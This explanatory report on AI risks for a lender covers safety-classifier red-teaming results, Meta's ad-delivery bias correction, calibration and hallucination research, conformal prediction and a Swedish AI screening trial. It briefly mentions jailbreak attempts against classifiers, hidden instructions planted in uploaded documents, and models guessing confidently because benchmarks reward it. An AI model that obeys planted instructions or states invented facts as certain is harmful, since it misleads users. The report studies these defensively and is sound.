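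There is less evidence on blocked attacks than on cost, because serious flaws are rare. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the original pair and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. Even if the exchange classifier were no better than the original pair, testers would find two or fewer flaws in that many queries about one time in five. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks on the final version, nobody found a method that got it to answer all eight questions in full detail. The paid testers had not found one for the earlier two-stage version either, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

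The lender can price a filter in the same way. On its 100,000 conversations a year, a filter that refused 0.38% would interrupt 380, and one that refused 0.05% would interrupt 50. If staff took over each one for £3, that would cost £1,140 or £150. If the lender also spent £20,000 a year on running its model, the first filter's 23% computing overhead would add £4,600 and the second's 1% would add £200, for yearly totals of £5,740 and £350. Anthropic's classifiers look for weapons content, so the lender could not use them against hidden instructions in uploaded documents. If a vendor sells a filter for that purpose, the lender can ask for its refusal rate, the computation it adds and the success rate of attacks adapted to it.

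## Reducing bias in Meta's ad delivery

The third risk in the lender's register, unequal treatment of applicants, can begin before anyone opens the chatbot. If the lender advertises its loans on Facebook and the ad goes mostly to men, some women who would have qualified never apply. Comparing outcomes among applicants will not reveal the problem, because the comparison excludes these women.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, built the Variance Reduction System under a legal settlement to address this risk. The system changes who sees an ad while the ad is running. An outside firm reviewed the results, and researchers with no access to Meta's internal data tested the system with their own ads.

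### How an ad for everyone reaches one group

An advertiser chooses an audience, a budget and a goal, such as visits to its website. Meta then uses an auction, described in its paper *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023), to decide which members of that audience see the ad. Each time someone scrolls towards an advertising slot, the ads aimed at that person compete for it. Meta multiplies each advertiser's bid by the estimated chance that the person will do what the advertiser wants, then takes the ad's quality into account. The ad with the highest total wins. Each showing of an ad is called an impression.

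A machine learning model estimates this chance from past behaviour, such as clicks. If men have clicked more often on ads for engineering jobs, the model will give men higher estimates, and a new engineering ad will win more auctions for men even if the employer targeted everyone. Competition can have the same effect. If shops bid heavily to reach women, a job ad that bids the same for everyone will lose more of the auctions for women.

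*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) summarises the research that exposed this bias. In 2019, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues ran pairs of ads to separate the effect of the platform's algorithms from the advertiser's choices, and found that delivery was skewed by gender and race. Later studies found skews in the delivery of job and education ads that may break anti-discrimination law.

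After a 2019 settlement with civil rights organisations, Meta had already stopped advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, gender or ZIP code. For these ads, it also replaced "lookalike" audiences, which consist of people who resemble an advertiser's customers, with Special Ad Audiences, which it built without using age, gender or ZIP code. Sapiezynski and colleagues tested Special Ad Audiences in 2022 and found that demographic bias persisted. Removing gender from the data does little to prevent such bias if people's behaviour reveals their gender.

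### The 2022 settlement

On 21 June 2022, the US Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, which bans housing discrimination, and announced a settlement the same day. The complaint alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on protected characteristics, such as race and sex, to determine who received housing ads. Reuters (2022) reported that Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $115,054, the highest civil penalty the law allowed.

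Such a small penalty would hardly have influenced a company of Meta's size. The Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms* page lists the other terms, which were more demanding. Meta had to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads and develop a system to reduce disparities in the delivery of those ads. It also had to agree numerical targets with the department and let an outside reviewer check its compliance.

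The settlement covered only housing. *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) reports that Meta chose to extend the system to US job and credit ads in 2023, and announced that housing and job ads in Canada would follow. No court set targets for these additions.

### Three points of intervention

Developers can reduce bias by changing the data, the training or the outputs. Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), who work at Meta and built the system, describe all three approaches in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*.

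Pre-processing removes bias from the data before a model learns from it. A developer might transform the records so that they no longer reveal a person's gender. In-processing adds fairness to the model's training objective, for example by penalising the model when its predictions differ too much between groups. This usually reduces accuracy somewhat and, as the face-image study in Stanford HAI's review found, can weaken other properties too. Post-processing adjusts the model's outputs without changing the model itself. A recruitment site could reorder a list of candidates, or a bank could set different score thresholds for different groups.

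The Variance Reduction System belongs to the last group, because it adjusts the bids that enter the auction and leaves the prediction model unchanged. Meta had already tried intervening at earlier stages, by limiting targeting and by looking for sensitive inputs to remove from the models that deliver housing, job and credit ads. Neither step deals with competition between advertisers or with real differences in what people click on. Even a perfectly accurate model would show fewer physics jobs to women who, in Meta's example, express less interest in physics careers because they have had fewer role models.

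Acting on delivery also lets Meta reduce a disparity without first finding its source. Meta's *A new system to help ensure ads are delivered fairly* (2023) states the aim of reducing differences between groups "no matter the cause". However, the cause remains, so the system has to keep correcting every ad for as long as it runs.

### How the system works

The system starts by estimating who could have seen the ad. This eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has received at least one ad of any kind from Meta in the past 30 days. Meta aims to sample 6,000 of these people and adds up the impressions each group received from all advertisers. Heavy users therefore count for more. If an audience has equal numbers of men and women but the men see twice as many ads, the eligible audience is two-thirds male by this measure.

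Once enough people have seen the ad, the system counts the ad's impressions by group. Users report their gender, but Meta has to estimate their race. It uses Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines US census figures on surnames and places to give the probability that a person belongs to each racial group. Meta assigns a person to a group when the probability reaches 50%.

Meta then applies differential privacy to the counts, adding random noise to each batch of impressions separately to protect people's estimated race. Suppose the noise is typically about 10 impressions in a batch of 100. After one batch, it could shift a group's share by ten percentage points. After 100 batches, the errors partly cancel and come to about 100 impressions in 10,000, or one percentage point. The measured shares are therefore much less reliable for ads with few impressions.

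The system compares the two sets of shares and decides how to bid for the next person without receiving that person's gender or race. One program, called a controller, handles gender and another handles estimated race. Each receives the direction of the current gap (for example, too few women) and a numerical summary of the person's activity on Meta's apps. Meta trained the controllers in a simulation, where they gained a point for each impression that went to an under-served group and lost one for each to an over-served group. They received only the noisy total for each batch, so they had to learn which kinds of user tended to narrow the gap. This can work only because people's activity partly reveals their gender and race.

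The controllers then vote. If both favour raising the bid, the system multiplies it:

total bid = advertiser's bid × multiplier + quality score

Here the advertiser's bid already includes the estimated chance of a click or other action. To raise a bid, the system multiplies it by a fixed number, large enough to have put about 40% of housing ads at the top of past auctions. If there is no majority for raising the bid, one version of the system leaves it unchanged, and a second version lowers it by enough to have put about 85% of ads at the bottom. The system repeats the measurement and adjusts later bids throughout the campaign.

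Timmaraju and colleagues tested both versions on live ads for two weeks. The first version reduced the share of ads with a gap above 10% by 54% for gender and 30% for estimated race. The second, which could also lower bids, reduced it by 76% and 54%. Both did better in simulation, partly because the simulated auctions did not fully match real ones. The second version's reductions there were 92% and 68%.

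### Measuring the gap

Meta and the Justice Department call the difference between the eligible and actual audiences "variance", although it is not the variance that statisticians use. It is half the sum of the differences between each group's two shares:

gap = ½ × Σ |eligible share − actual share|

Suppose the eligible audience is 50% men and 50% women, but men receive 62% of an ad's impressions and women 38%. Each share is off by 12 percentage points, so the gap is ½ × (12 + 12), or 12%. To match the eligible audience, 12 of every 100 impressions would have to move from men to women. The formula halves the sum because each impression that moves corrects both shares.

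For race, the measure uses four groups: Black, Hispanic, white and everyone else. Combining them into one figure can hide a severe disparity for a small group. If Black users make up 10% of the eligible audience and receive no impressions, while every other group receives slightly more than its share, the gap is only 10% and the ad would meet the settlement's looser limit.

Meta also calculates the gaps for sex and race separately. If an audience has equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men, an ad shown only to Black men and white women would have a gap of zero for both sex and race. New York City's bias audits use a different measure, the impact ratio.

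Timmaraju and colleagues chose the eligible audience as the baseline partly because Meta's ranking algorithms do not influence it and Meta already restricts how advertisers can define it. But the system will reproduce any imbalance that remains in that audience, for example when it is drawn from a customer list that contains few Black people.

### Targets and reviews

The settlement's targets concern coverage, which is the share of housing ads whose gap is within a limit of 10% or 5%. The Justice Department let Meta reach them in stages. The reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, found that Meta met all of them between May and August 2024. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives separate figures for ads with at least 300 impressions and ads with more than 1,000:

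| Group and limit | Target, at least 300 impressions | Result | Target, more than 1,000 impressions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, gap of 10% or less | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% or less | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

The results had improved since the first review in 2023, when Guidehouse found that, among ads with more than 1,000 impressions, coverage at the 10% limit was 89.7% for sex and 77.2% for estimated race. At the 5% limit, coverage for estimated race was 56.7%.

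The lower targets for smaller ads are reasonable. If Meta chose 300 viewers at random from a 50/50 audience, the gap would exceed 5% about 8% of the time. With 1,000 viewers, that would almost never happen. The system also has less time to correct itself when an ad is small.

The coverage figures do not measure the system's effect, because some ads would have met the limits without it. If the reductions in Meta's two-week test also applied in 2024, about 27% of housing ads with at least 300 impressions would have exceeded the 10% limit for sex without the system, compared with 6% with it. For estimated race, the figures would be about 35% and 16%. On this rough estimate, the system brought about one housing ad in five within each limit, and most ads would have met each limit without it.

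Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's exactly, but both applied the same formula to totals that Meta had supplied. Meta proposed Guidehouse and pays it, although the Justice Department had to consent. Guidehouse also tested Meta's calculation process on artificial data. It found that coverage was sensitive to the 50% threshold for estimating race, but accepted the threshold as standard practice. It also found that Meta omitted some impressions, for example when it did not know a user's sex or area, and concluded that these omissions were too small to affect compliance. Guidehouse did not run its own ads, so it had little way to check whether Meta's totals were right.

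### A test from outside

Imana and colleagues, of Princeton University and the University of Southern California, used only the tools available to any advertiser. They ran each ad twice, once declared as a housing ad, which switches the system on, and once undeclared. Meta requires advertisers to declare real housing ads, so the researchers used six other ads that they expected to be at risk of skewed delivery: one for a hair product, one for golf, two for universities, one for insurance and one for financial services.

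The researchers built their audiences from North Carolina's public voter records, which include race. Each audience list contained 30,000 people, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Meta tells advertisers the region of the people who see an ad but not their race, so the researchers took Black voters from some regions and white voters from others, and inferred race from region. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20. Six ads, two characteristics (race and gender) and three audiences for each combination gave 36 pairs.

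The system narrowed the gap as the settlement required. The gap for race exceeded 10% in all 18 comparisons without the system, but with it fell below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The gap for gender needed less correction because it was already below 5% in 15 of 18 comparisons without the system.

The researchers could not see the eligible shares Meta used, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the ads with the system on. This makes the comparison partly circular, because ads tend to lie close to their own average. As a separate check, the researchers could compare delivery with the matched audience, which was about 43% Black and 57% white because Meta could match more of the white voters on the lists to accounts. With the system on, 42% of delivery went to Black users and 58% to white users. The system was evidently steering towards the matched audience, including an imbalance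 the researchers had not intended.

However, with the system on, ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. The drop in reach explains most of the increase in cost, because the budget was fixed and reaching 9.82% fewer people for the same money raises the cost per person by about 11%. The result is plausible because the system pays more to win people it would otherwise have lost, and may pass up people it could have reached cheaply.

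However, some of the loss may have another cause. Meta says it removes sensitive inputs from the models that deliver housing ads, so declaring an ad as housing may change the models' predictions as well as the bids. Less accurate predictions could make delivery more expensive. The two ads in each pair also went to different people, to stop them from competing with each other, so they may have faced different rival bids. The experiment measures the effect of the housing declaration well, but attributing all of that effect to the Variance Reduction System requires an extra assumption.

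The researchers also declared the hair-product ad as a job ad and as a credit ad, to test Meta's voluntary extension. The ad's audience was 43–44% Black when it was declared as a housing ad, 55–60% when it was declared as a job or credit ad, and 60–65% with no declaration. With the job and credit declarations, the gap stayed above 10%. The test covered only one ad on three audiences, but the system had much less effect where Meta had no legal targets to meet, and the lender's loan ads would fall into that category.

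### Does a smaller gap mean that more people see the ad?

It may not. Suppose an ad with a 50/50 eligible audience receives 1,000 impressions, and the system then closes the gap in one of two ways:

| | Impressions to men | Impressions to women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the system | 620 | 380 | 12% |
| Women gain | 450 | 450 | 0% |
| Nobody gains | 380 | 380 | 0% |

In the last row, men see the ad less and women see it no more than before. Researchers call this levelling down. The settlement allows it because Meta is not required to maintain the total number of impressions.

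Impressions are also a poor measure of reach, the number of different people who see an ad. Imana and colleagues point out that an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have a gap of zero. Extra impressions help little if they go to women who have already seen the ad.

The average loss of reach gives a rough idea of when the system helps the disadvantaged group. This estimate assumes that reach is proportional to impressions, and that the system closes the gap completely but reaches 9.82% fewer people. An ad that previously reached 62 men and 38 women would then reach about 45 of each, increasing the number of women by almost a fifth. But an ad that previously reached 53 men and 47 women would also reach about 45 of each, which is fewer of both. The disadvantaged group gains only if the original gap is more than about 5%. Most of the test ads had a smaller gap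 than that for gender, so the system probably showed them to fewer men and fewer women.

The hair-product ad fits this pattern. In four of its six comparisons, both groups saw the ad less when the system was on, and three of those four comparisons were by gender. In a fifth, one group saw the ad substantially less, without a matching increase for the other. These results come from a corrected version of the paper, which fixed an error in the original figures for men.

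Imana and colleagues also tried simply dividing the $20 equally among four separate campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the vast majority of 36 comparisons with the Variance Reduction System, this reached more people in each group at a lower cost. The system's higher cost therefore comes from Meta's design rather than from the need to balance the audience.

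Housing advertisers could not use this method themselves, because Meta bars them from targeting by gender or race. The researchers suggest that Meta could divide the budget for them, using its own estimates of race. But Meta would then have to sort individual users by estimated race before showing them an ad, which it designed its system to avoid. Splitting a budget equally also does not guarantee equal numbers of impressions, and the method becomes awkward with more groups. The test results are a good reason to look for a cheaper method, but a weaker reason to adopt this one as it stands.

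### Meta's position and its critics

Meta presents the system as an early attempt at a problem on which experts disagree. Austin, then its vice president of civil rights, wrote that the company could not wait for consensus on fairness before acting. Meta acknowledges that the system has fewer chances to correct small ads, that its measurements arrive late and that it may not be able to meet several fairness goals fully at once. It also says that protecting privacy can conflict with measuring fairness, because a company that does not know its users' race has difficulty showing that it treats them equally.

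The critics mostly accept that the system narrows the gap but argue that the settlement measures the wrong thing. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, sets out minimum standards on behalf of Upturn, an American group that campaigns for justice in technology. Under these standards, a system should count people instead of impressions, avoid levelling down and minimise any extra cost to advertisers. It should cover every legally protected ground, whereas Meta's covers only sex and race. It should also apply to ads for other opportunities, such as education and health care, and give outsiders enough data to audit it. Ebadolahi based the assessment on the study by Imana and colleagues, so it adds a legal and practical argument but no independent evidence.

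Another criticism is that Meta could meet its targets while leaving the ads with the most impressions uncorrected, because an ad with 1,000 impressions counts as much as one with a million. Imana and colleagues estimated the possible effect using nearly 33,000 political ads, for which Meta publishes data. The 10% limit for race lets 19% of ads go uncorrected. If those were the ads with the most impressions, they would account for 79% of all impressions.

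There is no evidence that Meta has used this loophole. The reviewer's results are weak evidence that it hasn't, since coverage was higher among ads with more than 1,000 impressions. But that group includes both modest and very large campaigns, so the results are inconclusive. Imana and colleagues recommend separate targets for ads of different sizes, which would close the loophole without changing the technology.

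Meta has also not published the batch size or the strength of the privacy noise. Imana and colleagues doubt that the noise justifies the difficulty it creates for auditors, since anyone who knows a person's surname and ZIP code can make the same estimate of race with the public method. Guidehouse found no sign that the noise had affected Meta's compliance.

### After the settlement ended

Court oversight of the agreement was due to run until 27 June 2026, according to the Justice Department. The proposed settlement filed by the Justice Department (2022) bound Meta only during the agreement's term. The Fair Housing Act still applies to Meta, but the coverage targets and the duty to submit to reviews came from the settlement.

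Public reporting had stopped well before then. Guidehouse updated its fifth review in December 2024. A year later, when it should have finished reviews of three more four-month periods, the Justice Department's case page still listed none after the fifth. The department had not updated the page since January 2025, so Guidehouse may have completed reviews that never appeared there. Meta had promised in December 2023 to post reports on its ads-fairness page "on an ongoing basis", but on 18 July 2026, three weeks after the term ended, the page showed no later update.

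Meta has kept at least some of the earlier safeguards. In May 2026, *Special Ad Categories*, Meta's rules for advertisers, still barred targeting housing, job and financial ads by gender or ZIP code, but did not mention the Variance Reduction System. In late August, ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to such documents, recorded a live version of Meta's help page on these categories. None of this shows whether Meta still adjusts the bids.

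Meta never reported the adjustments to advertisers, so an advertiser would have difficulty noticing if Meta had stopped making them. Much of the old skew could return at once, because the model that predicts clicks would still favour the same people. The lender can check whether men and women see its loan ads equally, since Meta reports an ad's audience by age, gender and region. To check by race, it would need a method like the researchers' voter lists.

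## Uncertainty: when a model should decline to answer or pass a case to a person

Wrong answers account for the largest expected loss in the lender's register, and the lender's plan to reduce that loss depends on a confidence score for identifying doubtful conversations. Chatbots do not come with such a score, so the lender has to find a way to produce one, check it against answers that staff have marked, and decide how low a score must be before a person takes over.

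### Calibration

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare a calibrated model to a good weather forecaster: it should rain on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance. To check a model in this way, somebody has to mark its answers. Here are invented results for 1,000 of them:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 118 | 59% |
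| 80% | 300 | 216 | 72% |
| 95% | 500 | 410 | 82% |

This model's confidence is close to its accuracy on doubtful answers but too high on the answers it rates most highly. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy weighted by the number of answers, is 9.1 percentage points. The company could correct for the overconfidence by reading "95%" as "82%", as long as future questions resemble the ones it marked.

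A calibrated score can still be useless for choosing which conversations a person should check. If the lender's chatbot is right in 98% of conversations and gives every one of them a confidence of 98%, its calibration is perfect, but staff cannot tell which tenth to read. They need a score that is usually lower for wrong answers than for right ones. A poorly calibrated score may do this well, because staff only use it to rank the conversations.

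### Where a confidence score comes from

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of categories. It gives each category a number, the numbers add up to 1, and developers often treat the highest as the classifier's confidence. This needs no extra computation, but the numbers may not be calibrated. A language model answering multiple-choice questions works similarly, giving a probability to each letter. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's 2023 results for GPT-4, whose probabilities were well calibrated after learning to predict text but less so after reinforcement learning. They argue that text prediction penalises probabilities that are consistently too high or too low, whereas reinforcement learning may reward something else. Most commercial chatbots have had this later training, so a buyer should not assume that their probabilities are calibrated.

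A second method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. A model that doesn't know the answer often gives arbitrary answers that contradict one another, as *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

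The same team tested the method on four models in a follow-up published in Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Each model answered 4,326 short factual questions twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were not, it declined to answer. The error rates below follow from the scores in the paper:

| Model | Right, without check | Wrong, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
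|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors for three of the models and one-third for Opus 4.5. It also removed some correct answers, including more than a quarter of Grok 4's. Most of the remaining errors were wrong answers that a model gave twice, so they looked reliable. The check also requires running the model three times per question. Newer models have since replaced all four, so a company would need to repeat the test on the model it uses.

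The easiest method is to ask the model how confident it is, but this method has the weakest evidence. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions, compares models' stated confidence with their accuracy. In the results that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, most models had calibration errors above 70%, and none answered more than 30% of the questions correctly. The stated confidence of most models must therefore have been close to 100%, even though most of their answers were wrong. The results date from 2025, and stated confidence is probably least reliable on questions this hard.

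For a chatbot that writes free text, agreement between answers is the best of the three methods to try first. The lender can compare all three with little effort on the same marked conversations by checking how many errors fall in the 10% of conversations that each method ranks lowest for confidence.

### Why guessing pays

A model that declined to answer whenever it was unsure would need less checking. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, studied why models often guess instead, producing plausible but false statements called hallucinations.

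Kalai and colleagues' explanation starts with how models learn to predict text. A model can learn the patterns in spelling, but there is no pattern from which it could work out someone's birthday. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model at this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors. However, a finished model can avoid hallucinating by saying that it doesn't know.

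They argue that benchmarks discourage models from declining to answer. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while a model that declines has none. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined give no credit for declining. The tenth, WildBench, gives some, but may still score "I don't know" below a reply with invented facts. Developers use benchmark scores to choose between models and training methods, so they may select models that guess.

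Kalai and colleagues propose to state a confidence threshold, *t*, in each question and charge *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and declining earns zero. For a model whose chance of being right is *p*,

expected score = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) At 60% confidence, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should decline. At 80% it is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should answer. A threshold of 0.9 raises the penalty to 9 points.

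OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, compares two of the company's models on the same kind of short factual question. The last row below applies the 3-point penalty to its figures:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |
| Points per 100 questions with no penalty | 22 | 24 |
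| Points per 100 questions with a 3-point penalty | −56 | −201 |

The older o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy, although it makes almost three times as many errors. With the penalty applied, the more cautious model ranks higher. But both models score below the zero that a model would get by declining every question, and even the more cautious one was wrong in over half of the answers it gave.

The 2026 paper repeated the comparison and added a test with instructions to make a best guess. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, while its error rate rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Only about one in eleven of the extra answers was right, so withholding them had been sensible.

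Telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer helps, but not enough. The four models in the agreement test declined more often as the stated penalty rose. Without the agreement check, all four still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

This evidence shows that ordinary scoring rewards guessing, but it gives weaker support to the claim that scoring causes models to guess, because Kalai and colleagues did not train otherwise identical models under different scoring rules. OpenAI also released a model that declined half the questions, with some loss of accuracy, so developers can resist the incentive. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge the practical difficulty that people rarely tell a chatbot how serious a mistake would be, even though this varies greatly, from a made-up acronym to a wrong weight limit for a lift.

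### How often current models guess

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, published *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark that does penalise errors. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score runs from −100 to 100, and zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. A wrong answer therefore loses as many points as a right one gains, so by the formula above, guessing is worthwhile at any confidence over 50%.

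The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. The rest of those questions are ones the model declined or answered only in part. A rate of 90% therefore does not mean that 90% of the model's answers are wrong.

In Stanford HAI's 2026 report, hallucination rates for 26 models ranged from 22% for a test version of Grok 4.20 to 94% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B. Models have improved quickly on this benchmark. At its launch in November 2025, only four of 40 models had a net score above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By April 2026, the lowest hallucination rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience Index* was 17%. In December, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest net score in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, 67,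 and two Gemini 4 models had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not directly comparable with earlier ones. But most models score lower on it, so the change cannot explain the improvement.

A model that answers more questions correctly does not necessarily guess less on the rest. Fable 5.2 had the highest share of correct answers of any model, at 79%. Its net score was 67, so it must have answered about 12% wrongly and declined or partly answered about 9%. Its hallucination rate was therefore about 57% (12 of the remaining 21%). LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had a rate of only 8%, but it probably answers few questions correctly and declines most. OpenAI notes that a small model can find it easier to recognise its limits, because a model with no Māori can simply decline a question in that language, while one with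 a little Māori has to judge how reliable its answer would be.

The lender's chatbot answers mainly from the lender's own documents, so a general-knowledge benchmark doesn't predict its error rate well. Stanford HAI also reports a test of summarising news articles, in which the 15 best models added false information to between 1.8% and 5.4% of their summaries. That task is closer to the chatbot's work, but the lender still needs error rates from its chatbot's own conversations.

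### Setting a threshold

If the score is calibrated, the lender can work out the threshold from its costs. If an error costs £50 and a review costs £3, a review saves money on average when the chance of an error is above 3/50, or 6%, so conversations with a confidence below 94% should go to a person. If staff can't review that many, the lender can lower the threshold and accept more errors, or hire more people.

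If the score is not calibrated, the lender can sort several hundred marked conversations by score and count the errors above each possible threshold. It should then test the threshold it chooses on a second set of marked conversations, because the one that looks best on the first set will look best partly by luck.

Split conformal prediction makes this procedure more exact by turning any score into a rule with a guaranteed error rate, even if the score is badly calibrated. Suppose the lender also has a classifier that sorts customers' messages into four categories: new loans, repayments, complaints and fraud. For each message, the lender wants a short list of possible categories that omits the right one no more than 10% of the time.

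1. Staff establish the right category for 99 past messages that the classifier did not see in training.
2. For each message, the lender subtracts the probability that the classifier gave to the right category from 1. A high result means that the classifier did badly.
3. It sorts the 99 results and finds the cut-off. With *n* cases and an error target of *α*, the cut-off is the result in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.9, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest.
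4. For each new message, it lists every category whose result is no higher than the cut-off.

Suppose the 90th smallest result is 0.8. The list then includes every category that the classifier gives a probability of at least 20%. If a message gets 70% for repayments, 25% for complaints and 5% for fraud, the list contains repayments and complaints, so the lender passes the message to a person. If only one category reaches 20%, the software can handle the message.

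The list is guaranteed to contain the right category at least 90% of the time. If the new message comes from the same source as the old ones, its result is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when ranked with the other 99. It is at or below the cut-off if it takes one of the first 90, which has a probability of 90/100. The guarantee holds whatever the quality of the classifier, but a poor one would produce longer lists, and staff would have more messages to read.

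The 90% is an average over all the sets of 99 messages the lender might have drawn. For one particular set, the true figure will typically be within about three percentage points of 90%, or within one point if the set has 999 messages.

The guarantee also applies to all messages together, but the lender cares most about those the software handles alone. Suppose the software handles 60 of every 100 messages alone because their lists contain a single category. If all ten misses fall among those 60, the software mishandles 17% of them.

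Some groups of customers can fare worse in the same way. If 80% of customers write in their first language and the list is right for 95% of them, it could be right for only 70% of the others and still be right for 90% overall. The lender can calculate a separate cut-off for each group, but it then needs at least nine marked messages from each group for a 10% error target.

The guarantee fails when new messages no longer resemble the old ones. If interest rates rise and many borrowers start to ask for payment holidays, the classifier may misjudge a kind of message that barely appeared among the 99. The guarantee also fails if the lender changes the model or if someone words messages to fool it. The calculation would not reveal these problems, so the lender has to keep marking new messages and recalculating the cut-off.

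### Breast screening in Sweden

A large Swedish trial tested using a score to decide how much human attention each case receives. In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each set of X-ray images. Several countries struggle to keep this up because experienced breast radiologists are scarce, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias in the Radiological Interpretation of Breast Cancer Imaging Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

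*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which, between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readings without AI. In the AI group, the program Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, on a scale where each score was meant to go to about a tenth of examinations. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, Transpara also marked suspicious areas on the images.

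Hernström and colleagues reported on detection, false alarms and workload. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, added data on interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the last one.

| | AI-supported | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
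| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms (called back, no cancer found) | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of all cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer not called back) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group, with almost the same number of false alarms and 44% fewer readings. Radiologists' time may not have fallen by the same percentage, because a reading with AI marks could take longer or shorter than one without.

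The trial's main result is the rate of interval cancers, which include the cancers that screening missed. The rate was 12% lower in the AI group, but the difference could be due to chance. The trial's goal was to show that the rate was not more than 20% higher with AI. The data are consistent with anything from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial narrowly met that goal.

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but doctors later diagnosed only about 11 fewer interval cancers there. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed within two years without AI. Finding them early may save lives, or some might never have caused harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. The types of cancer favour the first explanation. Hernström and colleagues report that the additional invasive cancers were mainly small and had not reached the lymph nodes, and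 that the least aggressive kind of non-invasive cancer did not increase. Longer follow-up would be needed to show an effect on deaths.

Other studies broadly agree on detection. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that cancer detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings after Denmark introduced AI. It also reports a German study of 463,094 women, in which the rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither study assigned women at random. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) pools three prospective trials, including the Swedish one, and finds a 13% increase in detection that could be due to chance. The paper advises against using that figure because the trials were designed to answer different questions.

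### What the trial supports

Transpara's score estimates the risk that a woman has cancer, not how uncertain the program is. An image with an obvious tumour scores 10 and gets two readers, even if the program's uncertainty is very low. Routing by uncertainty would send the second reader to images with mid-range scores, where the program cannot clearly separate cancer from no cancer. The trial is good evidence for using a tested score to decide which cases people should examine most closely, but it provides no evidence that agreement between a chatbot's answers, or its stated confidence, would work as well.

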